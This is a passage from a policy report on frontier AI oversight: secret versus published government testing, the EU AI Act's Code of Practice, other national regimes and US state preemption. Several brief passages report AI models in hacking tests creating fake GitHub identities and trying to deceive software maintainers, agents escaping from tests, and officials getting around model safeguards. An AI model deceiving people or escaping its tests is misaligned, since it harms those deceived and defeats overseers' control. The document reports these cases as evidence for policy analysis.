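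The argument is weaker for a compulsory programme, because the Department of Energy could demand the weights whether or not Halden wanted to be candid. But Halden's staff could still do the minimum, and testers may miss a model's oddities if the staff don't mention them. Aviation has partly solved this problem through a confidential system, in use since 1976, in which American pilots report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the reports so that others can learn from them. Removing names would work less well in AI, where there are only five large developers.

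### The case against secrecy

#### Checking the government

A secret review can hide the government's mistakes as well as the developer's. If officials examined 20 models in a year and cleared all of them, the public couldn't tell whether the models were safe or the testers were careless. Careless testing is a realistic worry because CAISI has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. At several million dollars each, thorough assessments of two or three developers would use up that money.

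Officials could also favour friendly companies or punish others. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues on behalf of Protect Democracy that the Trump administration has done both. Earlier in 2026, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". On June 12, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on June 30. It had reportedly imposed them after officials found a way around the models' safeguards. That could be a good reason, but outsiders can't judge the decision without the evidence.

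Judges, inspectors general and congressional committees can examine classified records, and supporters of secrecy can cite this as a safeguard. It is an effective check when they know what to ask for and have technical help. But they mostly act after a complaint, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not complain.

#### Companies inside the process

Companies that have read the framework can plan their releases around it. Suppose one company, Halden, attended the August briefing and scheduled a 30-day review, while its smaller rival, Osier, wasn't invited. In December a bank asks both companies whether their models have been through federal review. Halden says yes, but Osier doesn't know whether it could have applied.

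Customers can gain an advantage too. According to the government's index, the trusted partners come from customer lists that companies submitted. If a bank that buys from Halden gets a hacking model a month early, it can fix flaws in its software before criminals get the same tool, while a bank that buys from Osier has to wait. The criteria for choosing partners could be published without exposing Halden's customer list, which publishing the partners' names might do.

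Companies outside the framework could also have an advantage. Nolan reports that they could catch up faster because they face fewer regulatory obstacles. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Trahan argues that oversight of AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

#### What other people could have learned

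Published government tests can warn people who weren't involved. By early August, Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub and tried to trick people who maintain software there. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the result doesn't show how the public products behave. But other testers could learn from the report that they should control internet access more tightly, and a secret report would have reached far fewer of them.

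### The model that Britain didn't test

A foreign institute can also check the American government's conclusions if it gets access to the models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of organisations on September 1, 2026, without submitting it to the British institute. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

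Anthropic gave no specific reason for the refusal. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that the company declined to comment, but had said the week before that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible. In a letter to the parliamentary committee that later requested METR's unredacted report, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said Anthropic had made clear at the release that nobody outside the United States had access. His account makes the refusal part of a general restriction, but doesn't explain why the restriction covered a government tester that had worked with Anthropic before. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for the restriction, though nobody has confirmed this.

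More direct evidence of American pressure emerged later that month. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the White House asked both companies not to share models launched on September 22 with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official called this the policy for every new frontier model. The British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release earlier in the month, so the policy may only require that American agencies test first. Even so, the delay can prevent a second review before release.

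### Publishing part of the results

Secrecy and publication can be combined in several ways, and two of the federal bills already contain parts of them:

| Method | What the public learns | Closest provision in a bill |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary with a classified annex | The conclusion, but not the sensitive evidence | FRONTIER Act: public summary and redacted report, with the full text for officials |
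| Confidential access for legislators | Only what legislators may repeat | Risk Evaluation Act: yearly plan for Congress with a summary of test results |
| Delayed release | Most of the evidence, once it is less dangerous | FRONTIER Act: developer may delay its own report during a confidential release, with no time limit |

Neither bill applies these methods fully to the government's own tests. The FRONTIER Act's provisions cover reports by developers and their reviewers. Press accounts of the American AI Security Act, which would require NSA testing, mention no duty to publish the results.

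A public summary would be the easiest to add. American laws often require an agency to submit a report in unclassified form but let it attach a classified annex. Congress could make the yearly plan public by adding one such sentence to the Risk Evaluation Act. A summary can still mislead, as METR found with Anthropic's August risk report, so an independent reviewer with access to the annex should check that the summary matches it.

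Briefing legislators in secret protects the evidence better but limits what they can do with it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be angry to learn how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he couldn't tell them what the government was doing. The public learned about the mass collection of phone records in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents, and Congress ended the programme in 2015. A senator who learned in a secret briefing that a popular chatbot was dangerous could likewise warn the public but not reveal the evidence.

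Delayed publication suits flaws that someone can fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, generally gives a software maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. Suppose the NSA found on December 1 that Halden's model could break into hospital systems, and the hospitals needed until the end of February to protect themselves. The agency could publish the result on March 1, along with how long Halden took to respond. Without a deadline, the result might stay classified for 25 years or more.

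## Rules in the European Union and other countries

In the European Union, developers must show officials much more of their testing than they show the public. The EU's 2024 AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in most American bills. Halden's first frontier model, at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, would be at eleven times the EU threshold.

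The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSIS lists four duties: developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against attack. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires the evaluation to reflect the state of the art and include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

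The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice drafted by independent experts. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. *Article 55* requires developers that follow neither an approved code nor a European standard to show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

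### What officials receive

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out what a signatory must send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models:

1. The developer adopts a safety framework at least two weeks before release and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.
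2. By the day of the release, it submits a Model Report. It may redact only what national security laws require.
3. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. The developer must first send an interim report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable.
4. The developer updates the report if something undermines that explanation. For its most capable models it generally does so at least every six months.

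The Model Report must contain all the test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. It must also describe how testers ran and scored each test, how hard they tried to draw out the ability being tested, and, where applicable, how the results compare with human performance. American laws do not require most of these details.

Under the Code, testers must also be at least as good at getting dangerous help from a model as the people who might misuse it. Halden's staff, who simply asked for help with biological weapons, would not have met that standard. The Code also gives 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations.

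The AI Office also gets at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. Suppose 40 of Halden's 200 conversations contained dangerous help. If Halden sent five at random, there would be about a one in three chance that none of them contained any. Officials can ask for more samples, but they would need to suspect a problem or make a habit of asking.

Some of the required information is commercially sensitive. Developers must outline how they plan to improve the model over the next six months, and the Code suggests that they also summarise new designs that make models much more efficient. On request, the AI Office can get a detailed description of a model's architecture, which Anthropic withheld even from METR.

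### When outsiders must test a model

CSIS notes that the Act doesn't require outside evaluators. The Code's first draft called for independent experts to test models with systemic risk before release. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that these experts could include the AI Office. Industry objected that the requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired one of the drafting groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* keeps the requirement but gives developers two ways to avoid it.

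A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must not score higher on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm. Because evaluators are scarce, the exemption spares them from testing every small update.

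But small gains can add up. Suppose Halden's reference model scores 60% on a biology test and each of its next ten models scores one point more than the last. Halden might treat every step as minor, even though the tenth model scores 70%. The Code seems to let each model become the reference for the next one if the developer has put it through a full risk assessment and the AI Office has the report. A model already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can also serve as a reference, even if no outsider ever tested it.

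A developer can also go ahead without an outside evaluator if it fails to find a qualified one. It must start looking early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Without this exception, a shortage of evaluators could block a release for months. But Halden could offer a low fee and demand the right to approve the evaluator's report, then tell the AI Office that nobody suitable had applied. The Model Report must explain why no outsider took part, so officials could at least ask what terms Halden had offered.

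An evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. Financial dependence probably means relying heavily on the developer's money, since no paid evaluator would qualify if every fee counted. Marlow, with its $5 million contract, would be a borderline case if it had few other clients.

In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for AI, described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act's text fits CSIS's reading better, because it requires evaluations without specifying who must do them. The difference matters little for OpenAI, which signed the Code. Meta could argue that the Act does not require outside testing, but the Commission might still decide that internal tests alone are not an adequate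 way to comply.

#### Evaluators' rights after release

The Code also gives outside evaluators access and legal protection that American law does not. After releasing a model, a developer must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to its most capable public version, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to both versions' written reasoning where available. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, and it may not sue them or close their accounts over their testing or what they publish, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service.

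The developer generally can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. If Marlow told Halden on Monday, March 1, 2032, that the filter fails in long conversations, Marlow could normally publish by April 12. Halden could delay publication longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Models that qualify as similarly safe are also exempt from these access rules.

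### What the public can read

A signatory must publish a summary of its framework and of each Model Report, with a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. This duty applies only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It would hardly ever apply if Halden could avoid it by arguing that nobody else needs a summary because the AI Office already has the full report.

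Halden could also remove "sensitive commercial information", which the Code doesn't define. The term probably covers more than trade secrets. For example, a bad score that would drive customers away is commercially sensitive even if it wouldn't help a competitor. Unlike California's law and the FRONTIER Act, the Code doesn't require developers to mark what they removed or explain why. Europeans can read the reports that California requires large developers to publish online, so they may learn more about a model from California's law than from the EU's.

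### Trade secrets in Europe

Under the EU AI Act, developers can't withhold a test result from the AI Office merely because it is a trade secret. Article 55 requires officials to treat the information they obtain according to the confidentiality rules in Article 78. According to Recital 167, the aims of these rules include protecting intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, as well as public and national security.

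The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret much as American law does. But one of its explanatory passages suggests that information can have commercial value if its unlawful disclosure would harm the owner's business or financial interests. Halden could argue that its 20% score qualifies because customers would leave if the score got out. That argument would probably fail in the United States, where the value has to come from an advantage over competitors.

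Even under a broader definition of trade secrets, the directive allows laws that require companies to reveal them in the public interest. It also protects people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing, if they act to protect the general public interest. Courts may still weigh disclosure against secrecy. According to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025), Germany's Federal Supreme Court ruled in a 2024 competition case that disclosure of trade secrets must be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate".

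A journalist could ask the Commission for Halden's Model Report under the EU's law on access to documents. The Commission may refuse to protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The journalist could cite a 2020 ruling in which the EU's highest court allowed the European Medicines Agency to release most of a clinical study report from the drug company PTC Therapeutics. The company had argued that the whole report was confidential, but the court expected it to explain how releasing particular passages would cause harm. The Commission could answer that the AI Act has its own confidentiality rules, and it is unclear how a court would weigh those rules.

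### What the Commission has done with its powers

In May 2026, European officials still relied on AI companies to offer them access to models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access.

Since August 2, the Commission has been able to demand information and evaluate models itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can evaluate a model when it lacks enough information to check compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel, according to RGPD's *Article 92*. The panel has 60 experts,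 according to the Arab48 article *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Halden, with revenue of $6 billion, could be fined up to $180 million. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in extreme cases.

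So far, the Commission has mainly asked questions:

- In late August it sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, outside evaluations and monitoring, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Other reports count the recipients differently.
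- In September it was building secure environments in which to test advanced models itself.
- On November 6 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests.

A request for information doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Even a duty to report everything would not give a regulator information that the developer lacks.

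The Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face break-in to its agents on July 20, so its first report would have been due by July 25, two days after the FRONTIER Act's deadline. OpenAI could have argued that the rules did not cover a research model it never meant to release.

The same limit applies to the Commission's power to test models, because the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only in the United States in September, so European officials might have had no right to demand access to it. A developer can avoid European review by giving up European customers, much as Monsanto could have kept its pesticide data secret by selling only outside the United States.

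### One finding under different systems

Suppose Halden releases a model in Europe and the United States on October 1, 2031. In September, Marlow tested the model and got useful help with biological weapons in 70% of conversations. Its report describes which ways of disguising the requests worked. Suppose also that the FRONTIER Act has become law without displacing California's law, and that Marlow, as Halden's IVO, repeats the finding in its regular report on December 1.

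| Who wants to know | EU Code | FRONTIER Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The result, the test method and sample conversations, by October 1, or October 22 with an extension | Marlow's full report, on December 1 | The published summary, on October 1; more only if officials investigate |
| Public and competitors | A high-level description, perhaps without the figure | A summary and redacted report by December 31, with a reason for each redaction | A summary of the result, on October 1 |
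| Journalist who wants the full report | Can ask; the Commission may refuse on commercial grounds | Can't get it through the Freedom of Information Act | The state normally has no full report to release |

Under the European system, officials get the evidence first and can act on it. The American public would at first learn less than American officials eventually would, but people could see that Halden had removed something. In California, officials might know no more about the finding than the public.

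The European arrangement works well only if the AI Office has enough capable people to read the reports. In 2025, the Code's chairs called for the office to have 100 staff in its AI safety unit and 200 in total to implement the Act. They had assumed that the strictest rules would cover 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the compute threshold. If an official overlooks Marlow's 70%, people outside the Commission may not have enough evidence to notice. American readers could raise an alarm about the figure if Halden publishes it, but they couldn't order Halden to withdraw the model.

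The EU could improve its system by requiring developers to mark and justify anything they remove from their public summaries. This would show outsiders which questions to ask without revealing trade secrets.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no frontier AI law and, as of September 2026, no bill for one. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records that in 2023 the government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before its November summit. It still relies on voluntary cooperation. If Halden released its model in Britain, the AI Security Institute would see Marlow's finding only if Halden chose to share it. Britain can do little when a company declines, as it found this year when the institute was refused Mythos 5.1 and a parliamentary committee was refused METR's full report.

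In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A regulator could close this gap if Parliament let it demand models and test records from any company that sells in Britain, but a law that only required companies to publish frameworks would not close it.

### Asia, Brazil and Canada

Rules elsewhere mostly favour reports to officials over publication, and few require an independent reviewer.

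| Country | Main text | Outside review | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Not required | The science minister |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | Not required | No general duty to report or publish |
| China | Interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | Optional; a company may assess itself | The authorities |
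| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023, as the Senate passed it in December 2024 | Depends on the regulator | The authorities; conclusions public, except for trade secrets |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that lapsed in January 2025 | On a minister's order | The minister, who could order some publication |

South Korea's law is the most similar to the American ones. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and send the minister the results. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for a frontier developer.

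Japan's law lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but sets no fines. Japan has done more to promote publication through the Hiroshima Process, an agreement it led within the G7. Since 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has posted companies' voluntary reports on how they manage AI risks, including their use of outside testing. The reports all follow the same questionnaire, so they are easier to compare than system cards, but companies write their own answers.

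China sets unusually specific pass marks. Before offering certain chatbots and similar services to the public, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. Technical guidance from February 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and at least 90% of its sampled answers had to be acceptable. The risks listed in the guidance mostly concern political content, discrimination and personal rights. The authorities publish the names of registered services but not their scores, so Chinese users can find out that a chatbot passed, but not how well it did or which questions it was asked.

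Brazil's bill is more about high-risk uses of AI, such as credit decisions, than about frontier models. Companies would publish the conclusions of their impact assessments but could leave out industrial and commercial secrets. The version introduced in 2023 would also have let the regulator, rather than the company, decide when outsiders must carry out or audit an assessment.

Canada's bill took a similar approach to audits. A minister with reasonable grounds to suspect a violation could order the company to audit itself or pay for an independent audit, and then to publish information about the audit. The order couldn't make the company reveal confidential business information. Information counted as confidential only if it had economic value because it wasn't public, and if disclosing it would cause the owner a material financial loss or give competitors a material gain. Because a loss to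 the owner was enough, Halden could have kept its 70% result secret by showing that customers would leave, even if its competitors learned nothing from it.

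## State laws, a federal law and who supports what

If Congress passes a law on frontier models, it must also decide what happens to the state laws that already require frameworks, reports and audits. Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or a floor, which lets them add to the federal rules. Suppose a federal law requires Halden to have one audit a year and Illinois requires two. Halden would need only one if the federal rule were a ceiling, but two if it were a floor.

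### What each proposal would displace

The June draft of the Great American AI Act had the broadest preemption clause, which would have displaced state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft defined development as everything a developer does or directs before deployment. General laws, common-law claims and rules on the use of AI would have survived. The clause would have expired after three years, along with the federal reporting and review duties.

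Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that many state laws don't separate development from deployment so neatly. For example, a state might require companies to test hiring software for racial bias before selling it. Such a law protects job applicants from a product in use, but the company runs the test before deployment, so a court might have struck the law down. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) objects to the draft for this reason, arguing that developers do all the core safety work.

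The FRONTIER Act, introduced seven weeks later, is much narrower. Section 9 of the U.S. House bill would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside review and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. It exempts general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and state purchasing. It has no expiry date. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws it targets.

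Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws in the same three areas, according to Baker Botts. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the bill would leave states free to protect children and whistleblowers and would preserve their common law on liability. The table shows the likely effect of each proposal.

| State duty or power | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
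|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and transparency reports (California, New York, Illinois) | Displaced | Displaced | Probably displaced |
| Yearly compliance audit (Illinois) | Displaced | Displaced | Probably displaced |
| Incident reports (all three states) | Unclear for models already released | Displaced | Probably displaced |
| Training-data summaries (California's AB 2013) | Displaced | Probably kept | Unclear |
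| Whistleblower protections | Unclear | Probably kept | Kept |
| Lawsuits under general consumer law | Kept | Kept | Probably kept |

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on a general law against unfair business practices, so a similar case could still go ahead under the July bill.

#### Uncertainties in the July clause

Courts would have to decide what "new" means in section 9. If it means any duty that federal law doesn't impose, California could still enforce rules identical to the federal ones. If it means any duty created after the bill passes, SB 53 would stay fully in force. The sponsors can't have intended that, because their summary names SB 53 as a target, but a judge might give more weight to the text.

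The bill could also leave a gap between the state and federal rules. Section 9 has no delayed start, though large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, California might lose the power to enforce its framework rules that day, but the federal duty would not begin until March 1, 2028. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

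Section 9 also blocks some mild state rules but may allow harsher ones. A state couldn't make Halden publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk. But a law requiring Halden to be able to shut its models down, as SB 1047 would have, isn't clearly in any of the three areas. The clause doesn't settle whether such a law would be blocked, though Halden could argue that the law conflicts with the federal system as a whole.

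### The case for one national rule

#### The cost of different audits

Companies that operate nationwide want to follow one set of rules. Suppose ten states each required their own annual audit, and each audit cost $1 million. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which the Illinois law begins to apply, would pay $10 million a year, or 2% of its revenue, for audits that mostly repeat one another. Replacing them with one federal audit at the same price would save it $9 million a year.

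So far, though, Illinois is the only state that requires an audit. The three state laws are also similar enough that a developer can often satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest version of each duty. If Halden reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline, it also meets California's 15-day deadline. States could reduce the cost further by accepting one another's audits.

Rules that contradict each other would be a bigger problem. Matt Schruers, head of the tech trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave an example at a December debate (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do so. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't resolve that conflict, because it leaves age verification to the states.

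#### Expertise and national security

Federal officials may be better able than state officials to judge a review of a dangerous model, because they have access to classified intelligence and the national laboratories. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal testing centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget, and few states would spend that much. But Congress can fund federal experts without stopping states from acting, and it hasn't funded them yet.

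The sponsors also argued that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". Someone can use a model built in California to help attack a hospital in Ohio, so Ohio has an interest in how the developer tests it. Sensitive test records would be easier to protect in one federal office than in many state offices. Protecting these records is a limited concern under current law, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to give the state unredacted frameworks or transparency reports.

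A commentary by LawAI supports federal legislation for a different reason. It criticises the federal government for using improvised legal powers in response to a frontier model and giving the company no due process. It argues that Congress should fix this, which Congress could do without displacing any state law.

### Estimates of cost, and small companies

CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends mainly on CCIA's assumptions about economic growth, and it doesn't measure what audits or safety reports cost a developer. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but only three states have passed frontier safety laws.

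Schruers argues that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses and may drive some services out of a state. Supporters of the federal bill reply that its thresholds protect these businesses. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill covers only a "handful of companies".

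The compute threshold excludes nearly every small firm. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 28 million hours on a good AI chip running at full speed. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $56 million, and the real cost would be higher because chips rarely run at full speed.

A few companies with little revenue could still have to pay for an audit. The FRONTIER Act requires audits of companies with at least $50 million in revenue over three years, or about $17 million a year, that have also spent $1 billion on AI. The state laws exempt such a company from their heavier duties because its annual revenue is far below $500 million. It could clearly afford a $1 million audit, which would take 6% of its yearly revenue but only 0.3% of its yearly AI spending.

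According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework would cover developers of very large models that have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It would therefore cover a developer that spends this much but has no sales, whereas the July bill would not treat that developer as large.

The problem for small firms is more serious under AB 2013, which has no size threshold, so startups and open-source developers have to publish training-data summaries just as the largest companies do. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) gave this as a reason for displacing the law in the June draft.

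### The case for keeping state laws

#### Experiments

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, calls states "laboratories of democracy" whose experience Congress can use. Once the Illinois audits begin in 2028, for example, other states can see what the audits reveal and how much they cost.

These experiments have limits, because the same few developers sell their models in every state. If Illinois's audits made Halden's model safer, people in Texas would benefit too, so nobody could measure the effect by comparing the two states. States can learn how a reporting rule works in practice, but they will find it much harder to tell whether it prevents disasters.

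Fiefia also objects to a three-year ban on state rules, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". He attributes the ban to the FRONTIER Act, but it comes from the June draft. The July clause has no end date, so his objection applies more strongly to it.

#### Protection if Congress stalls

Congress has debated AI safety since 2023 without passing a law on frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. If the ban had passed, no American law would require developers to publish a safety framework today.

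A federal floor would keep that protection, but companies would still face different rules in different states. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. SB 53 allows only necessary redactions, while the FRONTIER Act has a looser standard but requires companies to give officials an unredacted copy. A court could favour either law if it compared them as a whole, but if it compared them duty by duty, it could make Halden follow California's limit on redactions and also send the federal government the full text.

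The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points to the Clean Air Act, under which states can adopt stronger protections than the federal baseline. But California needs a federal waiver to set its own emission standards for cars, and in 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled three of its waivers. A similar waiver requirement for AI would let a hostile administration stop states from going beyond the federal minimum.

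#### Enforcement by state attorneys general

State attorneys general can act when the Justice Department won't. The July bill would keep part of this power. State attorneys general who opt in could sue over violations of the federal rules and seek the same fines of up to $1 million a day, but the US Attorney General could largely take over.

Suppose California sues Halden in March for refusing to give its IVO access to test records, and the US Attorney General files a similar case in May. The court would have to put California's case on hold. The federal government could then spend years on its own case or settle it cheaply. California could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

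Some federal control is reasonable because Halden could otherwise face dozens of lawsuits over one missing document, some from officials who mainly want publicity. But Congress could prevent duplicate fines without letting the federal government halt a strong state case. For example, it could let the first government that sues proceed and have the others join its case.

### Where the parties stand

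#### Sponsors and other Democrats

Representative Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead in AI. In June and July, he and Trahan backed preempting state laws. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that progressives in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts also objected. In November she switched to supporting a federal minimum standard that states could exceed.

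#### The White House

President Trump wants "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state systems, as quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). His December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

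The administration objects to more than differences between state laws. In February it told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, HB 286, which later died there. The bill mostly copied California's SB 53 and added child safety plans, according to Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill*. A White House worried mainly about conflicting rules would have had little reason to oppose the parts that matched SB 53.

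#### The companies

Anthropic's position has changed most visibly. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the company lobbied against the proposed ban on state laws. In September 2025 it backed SB 53 because it didn't want to wait for the federal rules it preferred, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. In June 2026 it wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", and its draft bill then proposed to override some state laws.

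Cimino says the company still supports preemption only in exchange for a very strong national standard. In a statement that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promises clearer wording on states' role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. thezvi replies that the draft doesn't offer a very strong national standard.

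The draft gives the executive branch weaker powers than the FRONTIER Act does, especially to write rules and stop a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, notes that a president hostile to one company could easily abuse powers like these. Anthropic has reason to worry about that, since the administration forced it to suspend two models in June. But that risk doesn't explain why states should lose their powers too.

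OpenAI supports the Obernolte-Trahan framework, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The company says it wants bipartisan legislation on catastrophic risk. It is also open to a proposal by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would require safeguards and give the federal government a role in testing.

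Google and Meta belong to CCIA, which wants a consistent national standard, though members don't always share their trade group's position. In February, Meta also launched two more super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to influence state politics.

#### Civil society and critics of regulation

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Under his proposal, a federal law would displace state rules only where the two directly conflict.

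In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year ban, predicting that the tech industry would "weaponize" it in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has argued since 2024 for a pause on state AI rules to give Congress time to learn what regulation is needed. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the centre-right American Action Forum, is more cautious and asks whether the June draft's preemption would leave states enough room to deal with other AI problems.

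### After the midterm elections

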